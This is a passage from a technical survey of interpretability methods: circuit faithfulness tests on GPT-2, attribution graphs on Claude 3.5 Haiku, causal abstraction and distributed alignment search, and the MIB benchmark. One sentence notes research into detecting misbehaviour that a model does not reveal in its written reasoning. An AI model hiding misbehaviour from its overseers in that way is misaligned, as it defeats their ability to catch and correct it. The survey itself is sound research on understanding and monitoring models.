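There are about 67 million possible sets of heads in the circuit, too many to test them all. Incompleteness scores were small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, such as all the name movers. But a greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the score as large as possible, found sets with scores of up to 3.09. That is 87% of the model's original logit difference, so removing the same heads can affect the circuit and the model very differently.

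The search looked for the worst cases, so 3.09 is not a typical score, but completeness requires the gap to be small for every set. One of the sets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. Because the sets mix heads with different roles, it is hard to tell from them what the circuit is missing. The simpler circuit did much worse than the 26-head circuit on random sets and whole classes, but about equally badly in the greedy search.

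A third test, minimality, checks that the circuit contains no irrelevant heads. For each head v, Wang and colleagues looked for a set K that makes

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

large. For example, once they had disabled three of the S-inhibition heads, disabling the fourth lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head passed, but two backup heads changed it by only 0.04, about 1% of the original value.

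### Missing steps in the circuit

The circuit consists only of attention heads. Disabling the first MLP block reversed the model's preference. Disabling any other MLP block alone had little effect, but disabling all the others together gave a logit difference of −1.1. The MLP blocks therefore do something essential that is not included in the circuit.

The inner workings of many heads are also unclear. Wang and colleagues do not know why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". They did not check whether the weights of the duplicate-token heads can compare names. Induction heads usually help a model repeat a sequence by copying the word that followed the current one earlier in the text. Here they seem to supply a position instead, and the study did not investigate how later heads use it.

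An early look at GPT-2 medium also suggested a more complicated process, since some heads that directly affected its answer did not attend to either name. The 26-head circuit is therefore good evidence about how one model handles a narrow set of sentences, but weak evidence about how larger models do the same task.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads might result from training with dropout, which rewards redundancy. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that dropout is not necessary. When they ablated one attention layer during factual recall, another layer compensated, even in models trained without dropout. They also found that late MLP blocks lower the score of the most likely next token.

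Layers can also counteract each other even when no part of the model is damaged. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, these vectors pointed in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Interventions showed that a layer cancels more when the layer before it adds more.

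This can make an ablation misleading. Suppose one layer adds 10 to the score of "Mary", which causes the next layer to subtract 3. Ablating the first layer also prevents the subtraction, so the score falls by only 7. But Patrawala and colleagues did not find the pattern in GPT-2, so it probably does not explain the backup name movers.

The effects of a single neuron can also cancel each other out. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) calculated the contribution of every complete route from a network's input to its output. In a small network for handwritten digits, one neuron was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". Many of the 16,384 routes from that neuron had strong effects, but these largely cancelled out, so a measure of the neuron's net effect would miss them.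 The method was tested on small image networks and a model of the retina, not on language models.

### Automated circuit discovery

Wang and colleagues built their circuit by hand. To automate the search, researchers need a fast way to estimate the effects of thousands of components. Attribution patching uses the gradient, which measures how much the output changes in response to a tiny change in an activation:

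estimated effect = gradient · (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original)

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass give this estimate for every component, whereas activation patching needs a separate run for each. But the estimate can be wrong if the effect of a change isn't proportional to its size. In the OR example, a small change to either circuit leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) lists slow runtimes, approximation errors and the need for non-zero gradients among the problems with patching-based methods.

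*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) points out that earlier methods treated a component as equally relevant at every token. They therefore missed differences between positions in circuits such as the one that predicts "Mary", where the duplicate-token heads act at the second "John" and the name movers act at the last token.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) automated the search for circuits made of sparse autoencoder latents, which they call features. They tested the method on subject-verb agreement and kept only the features with large estimated effects. About 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half of it. This comparison gives the features an advantage, because the feature circuits also include error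 nodes, which contain whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct. Removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely reduced performance.

For sentences such as "The girl that the teacher sees", they made the circuits small enough for people to label. In both models, some features detect the main subject's number and promote matching verbs. Others detect where the relative clause ends and help move the number information there. This comes closer to a full account of agreement than a list of important heads does, but the labelled circuit for Pythia had 86 nodes and explained only 21% of the behaviour.

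Marks and colleagues also disabled the circuit and measured how well the rest of the model performed. Disabling only a few of the circuit's nodes eliminated performance. This is evidence against a hidden backup like circuit B in the OR example, though the ablation may also have broken something that the circuit and a backup share.

### How the ablation affects the score

A faithfulness score depends on what replaces the missing components. Wang and colleagues found that replacing them with zeros gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual output. They instead used average outputs over sentences with three different names. Ordinary task sentences always repeat a name, so averages over them would have kept that information, and a circuit without any duplicate detectors might still have seemed faithful.

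Marks and colleagues measure faithfulness relative to an empty circuit, in which they replace every node with its average:

faithfulness = (circuit score − empty score) / (full model score − empty score)

Suppose the full model scores 3.5 and the circuit scores 3.0. If the empty circuit scores 0, faithfulness is 3.0 / 3.5, or 86%. If a different ablation gives the same circuit score but the empty circuit scores 1.5, faithfulness falls to 1.5 / 2, or 75%. Faithfulness scores from studies that use different ablations are therefore hard to compare.

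The researcher also chooses which parts of the circuit to test. Marks and colleagues left out the first third of each circuit, because the early components respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones. Their scores therefore do not cover how the model first detects the subject's number.

### Attribution graphs

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that MLP blocks are hard to include in a detailed circuit because a meaningful feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. They used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. A circuit can then pass through the transcoder's features instead of thousands of neurons.

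*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) developed this into a method for tracing a model's computation on a single prompt. The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The researchers replaced every MLP block in an 18-layer model with the transcoder's reconstruction. On test prompts, the resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's 50% of the time.

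To study one prompt, they add back the missing part of each MLP output as an error node and fix the attention weights at their original values. These steps guarantee that the output matches the original model's exactly, so the match is not evidence that both models work the same way.

With attention fixed, the effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

edge from s to t = activation of s · weight from s to t

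The edges into a feature add up to its total input before its activation function is applied. The features, input tokens, error nodes and possible outputs form an attribution graph. An error node has no incoming edges, so an explanation can't be traced back past it.

Suppose the answer "Austin" gets 80% of its input from a "Texas" feature and 20% from an error node, and the "Texas" feature gets 80% of its input from the word "Dallas" and 20% from another error node. Each step is 80% explained, but only 0.8 · 0.8, or 64%, of the influence on the answer traces back to the prompt. For one representative graph, Ameisen and colleagues report a completeness score, which measures how much of each step is explained, of 0.80, and a replacement score, which measures how much of the influence traces back to the prompt, of 0.61. This completeness score is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' completeness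 test.

A full graph can have millions of edges, so the researchers remove those with little influence. In a graph for an acronym, their default setting left 55 nodes, with a completeness score of 0.70. A looser setting left 236 nodes, with a score of 0.87. People then group similar features by hand.

### Two steps from Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph contained a path from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", as well as a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin".

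The researchers tested the graph in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model can use the state as an intermediate step, because a general disruption would be unlikely to produce California's capital.

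In another case, the model had to write a second line that rhymed with "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Changing these features affected the line's last word only when the change was made at the line break. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined, so the model may not always plan, or the transcoder may miss some plans.

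"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Its case studies therefore show that certain mechanisms exist, but they don't show how common those mechanisms are.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the graphs' predictions more systematically. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. The graphs predicted the effects of a change fairly accurately one layer later, but the errors grew considerably over further layers. This is a particular problem for an end-to-end explanation, which has to hold across many layers.

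### Fixed attention and error nodes

Attribution graphs show what information attention moves, but not why a head attends to one word rather than another. For example, after text that mentions "Aunt Sally", the model can complete a later "Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows "Sally" passing from the earlier text to the output, but not why the attention heads attended to that word.

The same problem would affect the circuit for "Mary". The S-inhibition heads change where the name movers attend, so a graph with fixed attention would show that the model copied "Mary" but not why it copied that name instead of "John". *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later addressed this gap by explaining attention patterns in terms of features and adding the results to attribution graphs.

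Error nodes can hide other steps. Ameisen and colleagues examined why Claude refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capitals. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace what led the model to refuse.

### Circuit tracing by late 2026

Researchers outside Anthropic can now make these graphs with *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a free tool for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. *ADAG* (2026) presents a method for describing such graphs automatically. It notes that manual studies had found similar two-step circuits for the Dallas question in Claude Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends the graphs to image generators, where the median rank correlation between a graph's predictions and the effects of ablations ranged from 0.57 to 0.69 across models.

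Labelling a graph by hand can take one to two hours. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) used a language model instead, for about 5 to 60 cents per graph. For 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the labelling model identified a group of features for the intermediate state or country. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling the group's activation made the answer more likely. On arithmetic, however, the labels were too coarse to capture the structure earlier studies had found.

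Patel and colleagues also searched for new mechanisms in 1,000 graphs from Wikipedia text. A language model picked ten graphs for human review, and two of these were interesting. In one, features for rivers were active before the model completed "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork". The text had not mentioned water, but the model went on to write "Fork of the Flathead River". Patel and colleagues suggest that the features reflect planning, though they did not test this by changing the features.

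AI agents can also run the experiments. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent the components of six published circuits, including the one for "Mary", and asked it to work out each component's role. Its explanations were often close to the published ones, but the underlying model showed signs of having memorised at least one of the studies.

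The published explanations were not always reliable either. Researchers had labelled one head in the smaller model Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but in 150 new texts it attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. A match with a published explanation is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood a circuit.

Researchers still disagree about what the nodes of a circuit should be. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that individual MLP neurons are sparse and predictable enough to describe directly, without first learning a set of features.

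Each attribution graph also covers only one prompt. The connections between features in the weights are the same for every prompt, but many of them link features that never occur together. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, studied such irrelevant or harmful connections in a one-layer transformer. Researchers are still far from an account of a large model that holds for all prompts.

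Two leading groups have changed their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure practical progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components. That team now concentrates on work that could help AI safety within about 18 months, such as detecting and finding the causes of misbehaviour that a model does not reveal in its written reasoning.

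## Evidence from testing a complete causal hypothesis

Circuit researchers usually start with a model's components and try to work out what they compute. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, start instead with an algorithm that the network might implement. They propose a place in the network for each of the algorithm's intermediate results, then test whether changing a result has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm. If the effects match for every such change, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning a simpler description that stays correct under intervention.

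### Adding three numbers

Suppose a network receives three numbers from 0 to 9 and outputs their sum. The hypothesis is that it adds the first two and then the third:

S = x + y

output = S + z

The researcher claims that a particular hidden state, L, holds S. The researcher tests this with an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that makes the same swap in the algorithm and in the network. For example, the base input might be (1, 2, 3) and the source input (4, 5, 6). In the algorithm, the swap changes S from 3 to 9, so the output changes from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. In the network, the researcher copies L from the source run into the base run. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12.

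This pair alone is weak evidence that L holds x + y, because the swap would also give 12 if L held y + z (1 + 11) or x + z (10 + 2). With (4, 7, 9) as the source, the swap would give 14 if L held x + y, 17 if it held y + z, and 15 if it held x + z. A full test covers all million ordered pairs of the 1,000 possible inputs, and the researcher repeats it for the place that should hold z.

A probe cannot replace this test. Geiger and colleagues describe a network whose three units hold x + y, x + y + z and z, and whose output copies the second unit. A probe can read x + y perfectly from the first unit, but swapping that unit's value never changes the output.

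A perfect result shows that L carries what the network needs to obtain x + y, but not that the addition has already happened. If L stored x and y separately and a later layer added them, copying L would give the same answers.

### The original experiment on BERT

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to natural language inference, the same task as in Ravichander and colleagues' experiments. The dataset contained sentence pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. An algorithm produced the correct labels by comparing matching words, then phrases, then whole sentences. BERT, fine-tuned on this task, reached 88.5% accuracy on a hard test set, while a bidirectional LSTM reached 46.3%.

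The researchers tested one intermediate result at a time, such as the relation between the two sentences' objects. For each candidate location, they took 1,000 examples that the network had answered correctly and ran all million swaps between them. They then looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap between members agreed with the algorithm and at least one changed the answer. BERT had sizeable groups for almost every intermediate result, but the LSTM's groups were much smaller. For the relation between the objects, the best location was in layer 4, at the adjective position before the first sentence's object. Swaps worked in only a few places for this relation, although probes could decode it almost everywhere.

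*Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation* (2020) had used the same kind of swap on a simpler task and found that BERT matched an algorithm on groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 examples. In both studies, the researchers chose the groups after seeing the results, which makes the fit look better than it would on a random sample. Testing each result separately also does not show that BERT connects them in the proposed order.

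Geiger and colleagues trained BERT on whole sentences and on labelled phrase pairs for every intermediate step. Without the phrase pairs, its accuracy fell to 54.5%. The experiment is therefore evidence that BERT uses relations it was taught to recognise, but weaker evidence that a network would learn this algorithm by itself.

### Distributed alignment search

These swaps replace whole hidden states, so they cannot separate two results that share the same neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the problem with a network that should answer "true" only if its inputs a and b are both 1:

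h₁ = 0.94a − 0.34b

h₂ = 0.34a + 0.94b

answer = "true" if h₁ + h₂ > 1.8

With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, changing a from 0 to 1 should make the answer "true". But swapping h₁ gives a sum of 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and swapping h₂ gives −0.34 + 1.28 = 0.94, so the answer stays "false" either way. The two units contain a and b rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher undoes the rotation, swaps the first coordinate and rotates back, the sum is 1.88 and the answer is "true".

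Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes it as activation patching in a transformed basis. For a single direction v of length 1, the swap is

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base) v

Gradient descent adjusts v, or several perpendicular directions, so that the network's answers after swaps match the algorithm's as often as possible, while the network's weights stay fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps on which the network and the algorithm agree. A later version, in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many directions to swap.

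Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The answer is "true" for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but "false" for (A, B, C, C). They compared three algorithms that all solve the task. The table gives the highest accuracy in the first hidden layer. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Proposed intermediate result | Learned directions (%) | Best neurons found by search (%) |
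|---|---|---|
| Whether each pair matches | 100 | 60 |
| Whether the first pair matches | 99 | 64 |
| Identity of the first object | 52 | 50 |

The network's answers alone could not distinguish these algorithms, but the swap results strongly support the ones that compute equality. The scores are somewhat inflated, because they come from the best of three runs and were measured on the same examples used to learn the directions.

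Geiger and colleagues also checked whether the network had computed equality or only stored the objects to compare later. They looked for the first object's identity within the directions for the first pair's equality and reached only 51%, so this network had apparently already compared the objects.

In a second experiment, BERT had to judge pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". The proposed algorithm finds the relation between the two differing words and reverses it if the sentences contain a negation. DAS reached 100% on the swap test for the word relation in layer 9. But unlike in the first experiment, Geiger and colleagues could split the directions for this relation into separate representations of the two words, with 97% to 98% accuracy. As in the addition example, the hidden state passed the swap test for a result although it seems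 to have held only the inputs needed to compute it.

### Can a swap create its own pathway?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a different objection. DAS searches for any direction that produces the right answers, so it may find one that works through a route the model does not normally use. Their toy network turns an input x into three units and copies x to the output:

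h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first unit varies with x but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always 0. Suppose we swap along the direction halfway between the first two units, (1, 1, 0) / √2, with a base input of 1 and a source input of 5. Because the disconnected unit varies with x, the swap activates the dormant one. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping the third unit would produce the same output, but here the third unit has not changed.

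Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 small on the task of completing a sentence about Mary and John with the right name. They used DAS to find two directions that encode which name came first, one in the neurons of an MLP block that had contributed little in the earlier circuit analysis and one in the residual stream. The MLP block has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions in its neuron space are disconnected. In the table, a 100% drop in the logit difference means the two names are tied on average.

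| What was swapped | Drop in logit difference (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in the MLP block | −8.0 | 0.0 |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Learned MLP direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Learned residual-stream direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Swapping one direction in the MLP block had a large effect, while swapping the whole block slightly helped the correct answer. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared without its disconnected part. This is good evidence that the swap created an effect the block does not have in ordinary runs. The residual-stream direction passed the same check.

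Makelov and colleagues also show that swapping along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one weight edit such as ROME. An edit could therefore work through a dormant pathway in a layer that does not store the fact, which may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in many layers.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". Hidden states naturally vary along some directions that later layers ignore, so a direction the model uses can have a disconnected part. They argue that even the third unit of the toy network would fail the check. Without its disconnected part, that unit's direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it raises the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5.

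That calculation depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45. Wu and colleagues expect that rescaling it to length 1 would make the loss larger, but the swap formula then gives an output of exactly 5, as it does for the suspicious direction after the same rescaling. The check therefore cannot distinguish the two directions in a network with a single output, though it can be informative in GPT-2. Makelov and colleagues note that the toy example is partly artificial, because rotating its hidden units would exchange their roles.

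Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything, and point out that the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answer. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure because several components often share a signal, so three with this effect could together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also object to a similar experiment on factual recall, which fitted each direction to a single pair of facts, so the direction may not work for any other fact.

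When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they also found the position information in the residual stream (70% accuracy) and hardly any in the MLP neurons (4%), so the two groups agree on where the information is in GPT-2. Requiring high accuracy would have ruled out the misleading direction in GPT-2, but it would not help in the toy network, where the dormant pathway gives the right answer every time.

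### When any algorithm fits any network

A rotation is a restricted way to match a network to an algorithm, and the definition of causal abstraction does not require it. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
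- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers swaps that use values from real inputs. Roughly, it holds because each hidden state identifies its input. A sufficiently complicated map can divide that state into parts, and a swap combines parts from two inputs. The map can then send each new combination to whichever hidden state gives the answer that the algorithm requires. The map itself therefore carries out the algorithm, much as a powerful probe can learn a task that the hidden state does not solve.

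The theorem only proves that such a map exists, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether gradient descent can find one. They replaced the rotation with a non-linear map, a reversible neural network. On the task with four objects, rotations worked much less well in the third layer than in the first, but the non-linear map was nearly perfect in all three. Conclusions about which layer holds the result therefore depended on the kind of map. When the network being studied was untrained and could not do the task, the non-linear map still reached over 80%.

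They also studied Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on the task of choosing between two names. The proposed algorithm has one intermediate result, the order in which the names appear. Only the two larger models learned the task, but the algorithm could be aligned with models of every size, and the alignment was perfect for untrained models. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex map aligned the algorithm with it nearly perfectly at every stage of training. A linear map came close to perfect alignment only once the model was fully trained.

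These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes a network that solves the task. However, not every search succeeded. In the task with four objects, accuracy for the identity of the first object stayed near 50% even with the non-linear map, probably because the map was too small.

A claim of alignment is informative only if researchers limit which maps they allow before they search. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when researchers have reason to think the model encodes the relevant features linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh accuracy against the map's complexity, a trade-off that the earlier debate about probes never settled. Even a linear map is not a complete safeguard, since it sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy on the task.

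The map can also be checked on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested it on names absent from its training data, accuracy was low, which suggests that it had partly memorised the names. Comparing the result with an untrained network would expose the same problem. Passing both checks would still not show that the algorithm is the only one that fits, because several algorithms can align with the same network, a finding for which Sutter and colleagues cite *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025).

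### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on shared tasks and models. The circuit part of the benchmark measures how far the behaviour of circuits of different sizes is from the full model's, with 0 as the best score. Variants of attribution patching that average gradients over several steps did best overall. Measuring the exact effect of each connection separately scored 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 small, but 0.49 in Qwen2.5, where one gradient method scored 0.01. The exact method was run on fewer examples because it is slow, and it may also miss interactions between connections.

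The other part tests whether a method can find a given intermediate result. For two-digit addition, the proposed intermediate result is the carried 1. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, which has no carry, the swap should change the answer from 42 to 32.

DAS learned its directions from the algorithm's answers. The benchmark compared these directions with neurons, principal components (the directions along which hidden states vary most) and the latents of sparse autoencoders. For the other three, a learned mask selected which units to swap. The table shows average accuracy across layers, with the best layer's accuracy in parentheses.

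| Method | Position of the right option, Gemma 2 (%) | Continent of a city, Gemma 2 (%) | Carried 1, Llama 3.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 79 (96) | 75 (84) | 52 (66) |
| Neurons | 56 (76) | 63 (65) | 52 (64) |
| Principal components | 55 (74) | 63 (65) | 47 (61) |
| Sparse autoencoder latents | 48 (57) | 64 (70) | 41 (60) |
| Whole hidden state | 43 (69) | 48 (64) | 35 (46) |

DAS had the highest average in most comparisons. Its lead over individual neurons suggests that it is often better to look for these results in combinations of neurons. But DAS learns its directions by maximising nearly the same quantity that the benchmark measures, so its lead does not rule out the dormant pathways that Makelov and colleagues describe.

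Latents were generally no better than neurons, which agrees with Kantamneni and colleagues' finding that latents rarely improve probes. Both results concern concepts the researchers chose in advance, so they do not show whether latents help researchers discover unexpected concepts.

No method convincingly found the carried 1, and in Gemma 2 the results were at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not compute a carry, or may encode it non-linearly. A more flexible map might raise the score, but given Sutter and colleagues' results, that would not by itself show which explanation is right.

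### What the score checks

Muratore and Mathis (2026), in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, point out that interchange intervention accuracy depends only on the algorithm's answer after a swap, not on how the algorithm reaches it. Their method therefore does not use the algorithm. For a multiple-choice question, they list the possible option labels and state that the base question should take the answer at the source's position. The method then learns the directions from the model's own probabilities for those answers. On MIB, it performed about as well as supervised alignment with the same amount of data and training.

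This limits how much of an algorithm a high score can confirm. In MIB's algorithm for multiple-choice questions, the first step gets the right option's position from a lookup table, and the second step retrieves the label at that position. DAS scored 96% for the position in Gemma 2's best layer. That is strong evidence that the model can use a representation of the position to choose its answer, but it doesn't show how the model worked out which option was right.
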